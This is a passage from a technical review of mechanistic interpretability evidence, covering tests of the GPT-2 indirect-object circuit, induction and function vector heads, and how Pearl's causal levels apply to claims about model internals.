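This difference should be small for every set $K$ inside the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences for the 26-head circuit and large ones for the 13-head circuit. But when they searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, the difference for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The 13-head circuit did about equally badly in this search.

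Minimality asks whether every head belongs. For each head $v$, the researcher has to find some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Other heads have to be removed first because the heads are redundant. For example, removing the three S-inhibition heads other than 8.10 leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24. Every head passed this test, but removing the weakest changed the circuit's logit difference by only about 1% of the full model's.

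The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because it ignores the direction of the change. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 removed, the logit difference is 1.91. Removing the third name mover, 9.6, as well raises it to 2.11. This increase counts as evidence that 9.6 belongs in the circuit, even though removing 9.6 slightly improved the circuit's performance.

The same set of results lists the whole circuit's logit difference as 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's 3.56 instead of 87%.

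### How the score moves with the method

Gaps of this size are easy to produce by changing how a circuit is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads at particular token positions, using means over about seven sentences per template. Those choices are reasonable, as are most of the alternatives.

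| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from single three-name sentences instead of means | Lower, though not reliably so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position instead of chosen ones | Lower |
| Compute the means over more sentences | Higher |
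| Use only sentences where the subject's name comes first | Higher than where it comes second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The result in the first row is the hardest to reconcile with the proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads, so ablating all other connections tests their hypothesis more directly than ablating heads does. With the positions they specified, this test gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, so it also fails to match the model.

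The last row is purely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the full model's logit difference is close to zero, the percentage can be very large, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands.

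Even when the method stayed the same, the score varied a good deal between prompts. An average near 100% can come from a circuit that scores above 100% on some prompts and below it on others. Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict that variation.

### Some heads matter, or these heads are the mechanism

Different ablations can give different circuits even when we know exactly how a model works, so the differences are not just measurement error around some true score. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of the same length. If we replace its value with one from another input, nothing changes, and the connection appears unnecessary. But the program breaks if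 we replace the value with zeros.

The choice of ablation has a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Replacing activations with their means over three-name sentences preserves the signal that a name comes next, so the test covers only the choice between names. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include the components that produce that signal. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task.

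This weakens the claim "this is the circuit" much more than the claim "these heads matter". A single well-controlled intervention can show that a head matters, and a different intervention that finds no effect doesn't cancel that result. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, for instance, adding noise to the prompt failed to detect the name movers, but swapping the first two names still found them. The circuit claim means that nothing outside the list is needed. If the list fails under one reasonable method, that is evidence against the claim, unless the researcher said in advance which method, and so which task, the claim is about. The circuit test also replaces nearly 99% of the model's head outputs at once, so small differences in the replacement values can add up.

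Lin and Liu make a related criticism in their 2026 audit of interpretability papers. They say the 2022 paper reports validation scores without stating the assumptions needed for those scores to support a causal claim. They are right that the paper leaves these assumptions unstated, but Wang and colleagues did look for sets of heads that would show their circuit was incomplete, and published the ones they found.

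### Tests of the circuit in 2026

Faithfulness scores average over prompts, and GPT-2 small nearly always prefers the right name, so a circuit can score well without explaining any of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked how often the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. Their faithfulness score differs from 87% because they use MIB's normalised version.

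| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Value from a three-name sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal constant | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With mean ablation, the circuit corrects about 85% of the model's errors. There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that makes more mistakes will match more of the model's errors by chance, which may be why the second row looks better on errors. The gap between right and wrong answers remained when Zhang and colleagues compared cases where the model was about equally undecided, which suggests that the errors aren't just close calls that any small disturbance could tip. Automatically found circuits had the same problem, including some optimised to match the model's full output.

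They then looked for what the original circuit was missing by adding 63 combinations of head and position, chosen from 3,574 candidates. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended circuit reproduced 75.1%, while agreement with the model on the other prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. Matched random additions did worse.

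The extension reproduced about 137 more errors but lost about 106 correct answers, so overall agreement with the model hardly changed. The improvement on errors would barely show in an average over all prompts.

In one of the mistakes they traced, the model answers "Vanessa" where "Katie" is right. The missing computation acts through the keys at the names' positions, making a name mover retrieve "Katie" less and a negative name mover retrieve it more. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had left the name movers' keys out of their search because they expected to find little there. That was a sensible guess for the average prompt, which was all their metric measured.

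The number of errors depends on how success is defined. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of its prompts right, against 99.3% in the original paper. The figure is presumably lower because the right name must score higher than every other word, not just the other name. Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names, so their results don't cover cases where the model outputs some other word.

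Other recent evidence on sufficiency is weaker than it looks. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) selects six heads by patching on 50 prompts and reports that they are 100% sufficient. But its measure adds up the contributions of separate heads, and the model never runs with only those six, as it would in a faithfulness test. Random sets of six heads scored 46.7% on the same measure. Removing the chosen six lowered the logit difference by 22%, less than the 28.8% drop from removing random heads. Mahale attributes the small drop to backup heads, which is plausible because backup heads also compensate when only the name movers are removed. Even so, these results don't support the claim that the six heads are sufficient.

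A different circuit might also explain the task equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different ones both match the model to within a chosen tolerance, and strongly non-unique if those two also share few connections. The 13-head baseline already makes the circuit for this task non-unique in the weaker sense, though it lies inside the larger circuit. *Case Study*, an online assessment that grades the circuit "causally suggestive", says that Méloux and colleagues found alternative circuits for indirect objects. But according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), their work used small networks trained on toy tasks. It shows that several circuits can fit the same behaviour, but it isn't direct evidence about GPT-2 small.

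### Changed prompts

If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces both names and the part where John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead made the model slightly more accurate, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause.

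This is good evidence for the role of duplicate detection, because the prediction came from the explanation and could have failed. But the three-step algorithm, taken literally, would discard both names, leaving nothing to output, and the model still chose correctly three times out of four. When researchers later searched for circuits on prompts where the indirect object appears two or three times, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections overlapping. The heads evidently do something more flexible than the algorithm describes.

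Automatically found circuits are less informative about changed prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took the top 5% of connections according to attribution patching and tested them on other versions of the task. A circuit found on two-person sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on two-person sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences, so it barely worked even before the prompts changed. The scores also depended heavily on the test sentences. The circuit found on sentences with the subject's name second scored −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on those with the subject first. Miller and colleagues had seen a difference in the same direction in the manual circuit.

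The heads seem to serve more than this one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used path patching, attention patterns and logit attribution on a seemingly different task and found that its circuit shared most of its components with the indirect-object circuit. That supports the descriptions of the heads, since a head that copies names or steers attention should be useful in other tasks. The indirect-object circuit is named after the task on which Wang and colleagues found these heads, but the heads may have a wider function.

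## Induction heads: how the evidence was graded and later challenged

Induction heads have a small part in the indirect-object circuit, where they help mark the position of a repeated name. But Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. They also graded each piece of their evidence, so readers can compare later findings with what they said they had shown.

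### How two heads find a match

When a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head predicts B. For example, suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley" and has already appeared once. When the text reaches "urs" again, an induction head at that position attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the logit for "ley".

One head can't do this alone. Its attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and the embedding of "ley" doesn't record which token came before it. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, has to add that information. It attends from every token to the one before and copies what it finds, so the residual stream at "ley" also carries a signal for "urs". The induction head reads this signal through its key and the current token through its query, and the attention score is high where the two match. If $t_i$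 is the token at position $i$, the head looks for an earlier position $j$ with

$$t_{j-1} = t_i$$

and raises the logit of $t_j$. The token at position $j$ has almost no influence on where the head attends, but it determines what the head writes.

A model with one layer has no earlier head to supply the signal, so it can't form induction heads. In GPT-2, which adds position embeddings to the residual stream, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head's query shifts that position forward by one.

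The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. On ordinary text, a head might promote a plausible next word without finding a match.

### Prefix matching and copying

Their definition has two parts, each with its own score. Prefix matching measures attention. The researcher generates 25 random tokens, repeats the sequence four times, and averages the head's attention to the tokens that induction would predict next.

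The copying score measures a head's output and is a form of direct logit attribution. The researcher multiplies the head's output by the unembedding, subtracts the mean and keeps only the logits that the head raises. The score compares the increase for the token the head attends to with the increase for all the tokens in the sample. Olsson and colleagues rescale this ratio from a range of 0 to 0.5 to a range of −1 to 1.

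They report both scores for three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head is a better induction head than the literal copying head when judged by attention, but a much worse one when judged by output. It attends to the right word when a sentence is given in English, French and German, picking the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the one due next. On the whole it also directly raises the logit of the right translation, but not always. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further, which is plausible for a head in layer 7 of 40. Direct attribution tends to underrate early heads for the same reason.

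The translation head's score of 0.20 is also higher than it looks. If the rescaling is linear, 0.20 corresponds to 60% of the maximum ratio, and a head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score about −0.85. The translation head does copy random tokens, though less cleanly than the other two.

The pattern-matching head works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number labels the line's category, determined by whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. The head puts about 65% of its attention from the colon on earlier lines in the same category, often skipping lines that share a word but belong to a different category. This is close to what people usually mean by learning from examples in a prompt. The head also passes the test on random tokens.

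### The claim and its grades

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token. They tracked this gap throughout the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, it was under 0.15 nats until early in training, then widened abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the correct token is typically about one and a half times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

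Induction heads formed in the same window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the models' predictions changed as one would expect. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues graded six lines of evidence separately for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. The table gives their grades for the second claim, with a dash where they gave none.

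| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
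| Some induction heads do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the overall evidence for two claims. It rated the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong and causal in small models, both attention-only and with MLPs, but as medium, correlational and mechanistic in large models. It rated the evidence that they account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models.

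Simultaneous appearance in training deserves its low grade as evidence. Models may learn at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and several other useful mechanisms together. The large models also had only about 15 saved checkpoints each, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they were not.

The architecture experiment tests the link more directly. A head needs information about the preceding token in its key, so Olsson and colleagues supplied it without a previous-token head, by mixing each key with the one before:

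$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models hardly do, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Matching on the previous token is therefore enough to produce the jump in small models. Olsson and colleagues present the modified design only for models with one or two layers, and larger models may also have other mechanisms.

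### An ablation that preserved attention patterns

Olsson and colleagues call ablation by far their strongest evidence. They did more than 50,000 head ablations, each using two runs of the model. In the first run, they recorded every attention pattern. In the second, they replaced one head's output with zeros and forced all later heads to use the recorded patterns.

The removed head could still influence where later heads attended, but not what they passed on. The measured effect therefore lies between the head's direct effect and its total effect. In an attention-only model, freezing the attention patterns makes each head a linear map, so, apart from normalisation, the ablation subtracts exactly the terms that contain the removed head. Nearly all the in-context learning in these models came from induction heads.

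Whether we freeze attention patterns during an ablation determines which heads get credit. A previous-token head contributes by changing where the induction head attends, and frozen patterns preserve that contribution even after we ablate the previous-token head. The ablation can therefore make the previous-token head look dispensable, although the induction head can't find a match without it. Frozen patterns also block any self-repair that works by changing where later heads attend.

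Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Zeroing a head might only disturb neurons that relied on its average output, or an MLP might need just one of two redundant heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore call the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism in such models. They ran no ablations on their large models because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size.

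Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning. They suggest that such an ablation damages ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that repeated text can help the model predict. The gap between the two losses can therefore widen even when the model has become worse overall.

### Testing the simple account

Even in small models, knowing that a head matters doesn't show how it works. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test on two-layer attention-only models. His team replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating that head this avoided. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches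 and the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%.

Causal scrubbing extends this idea from the pattern to everything that feeds into it. The researcher hypothesizes which inputs to a component matter, then replaces all the others with their values on unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before.

Researchers applied causal scrubbing to the two induction heads of another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. They chose tokens after which induction tends to help more than simple statistics about word pairs. The ordinary loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on a different text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of that 0.053 increase it avoided.

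Under the simple account, the head's query should need only the current token, its key only the previous token as supplied by the previous-token head, and its value only the token at the attended position. The table shows the percentage of the difference recovered when the researchers tested these three claims separately and then together. Each row below the first adds to or refines the account.

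| Account of the induction heads | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Includes the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Keys and queries also use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Allows for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Allows for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

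In every row, the joint figure is within two points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Three claims that each hold reasonably well on their own can therefore, when combined, leave nearly two thirds of the effect unexplained.

The query accounts for the largest gap. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token or to other copies of it, which changes the token's vector in a regular way. The induction heads apparently learned to use the changed vector, so replacing it with the plain embedding disrupts them. The exceptions in the last row mostly involve small details of tokenisation and grammar. For example, the previous-token head often skips a quotation mark, an apostrophe or the word "a".

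The 35% result shows that the simple account omits many inputs the heads use, even in about the easiest model anyone could have chosen. It doesn't show that the heads fail to do induction, since they attend to the right places and replacing their outputs harms predictions. The later accounts are partly fitted to the model, because the researchers revised them after seeing what the earlier ones missed. The recovered share is also lower across all tokens than on the selected ones.

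### Function vector heads

Most people who use language models know in-context learning in another form, called few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few examples of a task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for instance, the model answers "small". Few-shot learning need not involve copying, since "small" appears nowhere in the prompt.

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that certain attention heads output a vector that compactly encodes the task a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding this vector to the model's computation on a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. Researchers call it a function vector, and they call the heads that produce it function vector heads.

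Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama 2 7B.

They chose the two groups using different kinds of evidence. Their induction score is an attention weight. It measures how much a head attends from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, on a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. They did not require copying, so a head like the translation head, with a high prefix-matching score and a modest copying score, would rank near the top.

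The function vector score comes from activation patching. Let $\bar{a}$ be the head's average output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and let $\tilde{p}$ be a prompt in which the examples' answers are shuffled. The score is the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$ when the average output replaces the head's own:

$$S = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

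The shuffled examples no longer show what the task is, so a head that restores the answer must carry some information about it.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the function vector heads were typically at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. A test that removes one group can therefore easily remove heads that also perform some of the other group's function.

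### Yin and Steinhardt's ablations

Yin and Steinhardt removed 1% to 20% of all heads by replacing each one's output with its mean, then compared the damage with the damage from removing random heads. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy.

When the researchers simply removed the highest-scoring heads of each type, removing function vector heads did the most damage. Removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads, as earlier researchers had found. The gap between function vector heads and induction heads narrowed as more heads were removed, presumably because the two groups increasingly overlapped.

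They then repeated the experiment, but when removing induction heads they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it much more. The gap grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model removing either group had similar effects. The results were similar when they replaced the removed heads' outputs with zeros or the outputs of other heads instead of means.

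The order reversed under Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either group had no more effect than removing random heads.

Under the exclusion rule, a head that improves few-shot answers by matching and copying may well be exempt from removal as an induction head, because patching its output into a shuffled prompt could restore the right answer and give it a high function vector score. The rule counts every head in the overlap as a function vector head, and so exempts the heads that patching has already shown to matter for few-shot tasks. This makes it less surprising that the remaining induction heads matter little for such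 tasks.

The opposite test is more convincing. Removing function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still hurt few-shot learning a lot, so a head doesn't need a strong induction pattern to be important for it. But the rule excluded only the top 2% from removal. When Yin and Steinhardt removed 20% of all heads, many heads with fairly high scores on both measures could still be in both groups.

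The selection method also favours function vector heads. A score that measures an effect on few-shot answers is likely to find heads whose removal affects few-shot answers. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing guards against picking heads that matter for only one task, but the advantage remains because the induction score doesn't take answers into account. A researcher could compare the mechanisms on equal terms by ranking both groups of heads by causal effect, for example by patching induction heads on repeated text, and then testing both on few-shot tasks.

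The result also does not rule out that induction heads act as a backup. Whenever Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads with exclusion, the strongest function vector heads were intact and might have been sufficient by themselves. Removing both groups together would help test this.

### How much of the 2022 claim is left

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict to the two meanings of "in-context learning". They recommend keeping that term for few-shot learning and calling the other measure the token-loss difference. Their other explanations are that earlier ablations ignored the correlation between the two kinds of head and that much of the earlier work relied on small models.

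On the token-loss difference, their results partly support Olsson and colleagues, because induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. But this doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the difference. The measure averages over ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur and lists of worked examples are presumably rare, so a head that completes a repeated name like "Dursley" can lower the average loss without helping with a task like giving antonyms.

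The disagreement is about substance as well as wording. Olsson and colleagues meant their conception of in-context learning to include few-shot learning and every other way a model adapts to its context. They chose the loss measure because it was more general, and expected it to correlate on average with performance on specific tasks. The ablations show that the loss measure and few-shot performance can diverge, so evidence about the loss can't replace evidence about few-shot tasks.

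Olsson and colleagues graded their ablations as strong, causal evidence that induction heads contribute something in small models with MLPs. But in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, which also have MLPs, removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. The experiments used different models, replacement values and treatments of attention patterns, and the exclusion rule may also have left an important head in place. We can't tell from these results which of these differences explains the disagreement.

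Olsson and colleagues claimed only medium, correlational evidence for large models. Yin and Steinhardt later ran the missing ablations on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the results count heavily against induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues' grading of their evidence held up better than their hypothesis. They had warned about correlational evidence such as the co-occurrence in training, which would have misled anyone who treated it as proof.

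### Induction heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of the Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards, so the older hypothesis may explain part of the improvement.

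Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. One of them, head 8.17 in Pythia-6.9B, first developed strong induction attention, then lost much of it as its function vector score rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function vector heads turn into induction heads. They conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism from which models learn the more effective function vector mechanism.

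If so, induction heads could have been responsible for early few-shot learning even though the finished model hardly needs them. Ablating the finished model can't test this, since it shows only what that model depends on. The evidence for the conjecture is again that one thing follows another during training, which Olsson and colleagues would have graded as correlational. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads develop without them.

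They also consider that the heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. They think this fits less well with the damage caused by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores. But some heads could combine the two mechanisms while others don't. Their preferred conjecture is also incomplete, because some function vector heads never had high induction scores during training.

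### A comparison across 17 models

Evidence from larger models comes from a study of whether the attention heads that resemble human brain activity are the ones a model needs. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. They also had brain recordings from people who worked on the same patterns with pictures.

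They ranked heads in several ways, zeroed them in ranked order, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the largest extra drop relative to the random baseline, averaged across models.

| Basis of the ranking | Largest excess fall in accuracy, percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
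| Consistent encoding of the pattern across formats | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain recordings | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Attention to the symbol that occurs once | At most 0.3 | – |

Removing the heads ranked most similar to the brain recordings did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so the ranking identifies heads that matter somewhat. But a head's similarity to the recordings barely correlated with its patching score (0.017 on average).

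The last row is the most useful for the question about attention patterns. Over most of the range, removing heads that attend to the unrepeated symbol did less harm than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5% after 800 such heads were removed, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. The unrepeated symbol is the correct answer in five of the eight patterns, so a heat map would show hundreds of heads attending to the right place even though the model could do without them.

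Function vector heads attended to the same symbol in those five patterns. Pinier and colleagues conclude that where a head attends doesn't show whether it has much effect. The heads that attended to the symbol without much effect also matched human gaze most closely, with a positive correlation in every model.

This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that a causal score identifies important heads better than an attention score, and extends it to models ten times as large. Pinier and colleagues did not rank heads by prefix matching, so their result doesn't repeat Yin and Steinhardt's comparison. Heads that attend to repeated symbols need not be induction heads, which attend to the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

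The 42.6 points also partly reflect how the heads were selected. Pinier and colleagues computed the function vector score on the same kind of pattern problem they used to test the ablation, which gives that ranking an even greater advantage than it had with Yin and Steinhardt's separate tasks. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 of these heads reduced accuracy to zero on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. The model had probably stopped naming any of the options, so some of the damage may be to its ability to answer questions in general and not to its ability to follow the pattern.

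Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that other heads might compensate when the apparently idle ones are removed. They drew their random control heads from the whole model, and acknowledge that controls from the same layers would help separate a head's role from its location. Function vector heads cluster in particular layers in Yin and Steinhardt's models, so without same-layer controls it is unclear how much of the excess damage comes from removing many heads in the same part of the network.

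## Proposed rankings of evidence and the disputes over them

Olsson and colleagues devised their own grades for their evidence about induction heads. In 2026, several researchers proposed schemes for ranking the evidence behind any claim about a network's internals. Most put observation at the bottom and intervention above it, an order that comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. *What's your Use Case?* had already used the same theory to sort interpretability claims.

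### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals. Whether patients who took a drug recovered more often is a question about association, which researchers can answer from medical records. A question about intervention is whether more patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug. Researchers can't answer this from the records, because the patients who chose to take the drug may have been healthier to begin with, but they can answer it with a randomised trial.

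A counterfactual question concerns one case, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Even a perfect trial may not answer that. If the recovery rate is 50% both with and without the drug, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the half who would otherwise have recovered.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the three levels to language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

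| Level | What the researcher does | Claim this supports | Claim this does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Uses a layer's internal vector to predict whether the model refuses | The vector predicts refusal | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replaces the vector with a fixed one and compares refusal rates | Changing the vector changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
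| Counterfactual | Takes one successful jailbreak and looks for a change to the vector that would have led to a refusal | That change would have led to a refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

The first row doesn't support the stronger claim because something earlier in the network could affect both the vector and the refusal. For example, an early layer that detects violent words might change the vector and cause the refusal through a different path. The vector would then predict refusals very well, but replacing it would not affect them.

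Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers claim more than their level of evidence allows. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how they assigned levels to verbs. For example, they treated "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning, so a patching result described with it could count as a mismatch. Many researchers probably use "encodes" more loosely, so Joshi and colleagues call these "potential" gaps.

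### Where direct logit attribution belongs

Attention patterns and causal ablation seem easy to place. A researcher who reads an attention pattern only observes the model, so the pattern belongs under association. Joshi and colleagues put ablation and activation patching under intervention.

Direct logit attribution is harder to classify. It resembles observation because the researcher runs the prompt once, changes nothing and multiplies some recorded numbers. But the result also equals, with the sign reversed, the direct effect of deleting the head's term from the final sum. With the four invented heads, we know without another run that deleting B's term leaves C's 0.5.

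Pearl's theory represents a system as a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from others, plus noise from outside. An intervention replaces one of those equations with a constant. In medicine, nobody knows the equations that govern the patient, so researchers normally can't work out an intervention's effect from observation. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* applies the theory to a transformer, where the variables are the components' outputs and the equations are the attention and MLP computations. Researchers know all these equations, and an ordinary forward pass on a fixed prompt involves no noise, so they can work out the effects of some interventions on paper.

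Direct logit attribution works because the last step is a simple sum. The same equations determine the total effect of removing a head, but calculating it requires recomputing every later layer, which is what an ablation does. The two methods differ in what they hold fixed, and Pearl's levels don't capture that difference. Ablation is better evidence that the model needs a head because it measures the total effect, which is the relevant quantity for that claim, and not simply because it alters the run.

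The argument also applies to attention weights, but it supports a narrower conclusion. If position $j$ supplies the vector $v_j$, then setting the weight $A_{ij}$ to zero and leaving the other weights alone removes exactly $A_{ij} v_j$ from the head's output. The weight and the value vector together therefore determine how this ablation changes the head's output, but not how it changes the model's prediction.

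Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a particular head. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only the head's output, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. If an ablation raises the logit difference on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, the average effect is zero, but the researcher can still see both groups, which a patient trial could not reveal. Joshi and colleagues do point out that a counterfactual requires deciding what stays fixed, and they leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

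Their caution is better justified for claims about concepts. We have equations for the numbers in a vector but not for "refusal" or "the subject's name". A researcher can know exactly what changing the vector does and still not know whether the change removed the model's signal for danger or something that usually accompanies it.

Activation patching is also hard to keep on one level. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe it as estimating a component's natural indirect effect. If $M(x')$ is the component's output on prompt $x'$, patching it into a run on prompt $x$ gives

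$$Y(x,\ M(x')) - Y(x,\ M(x))$$

The first term combines one prompt with the value the component would have had on another prompt. In Pearl's theory this is a counterfactual quantity, although Joshi and colleagues class patching as an intervention. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that these estimates hide interactions between components. The two Qwen heads that recovered far more together than separately are probably an example.

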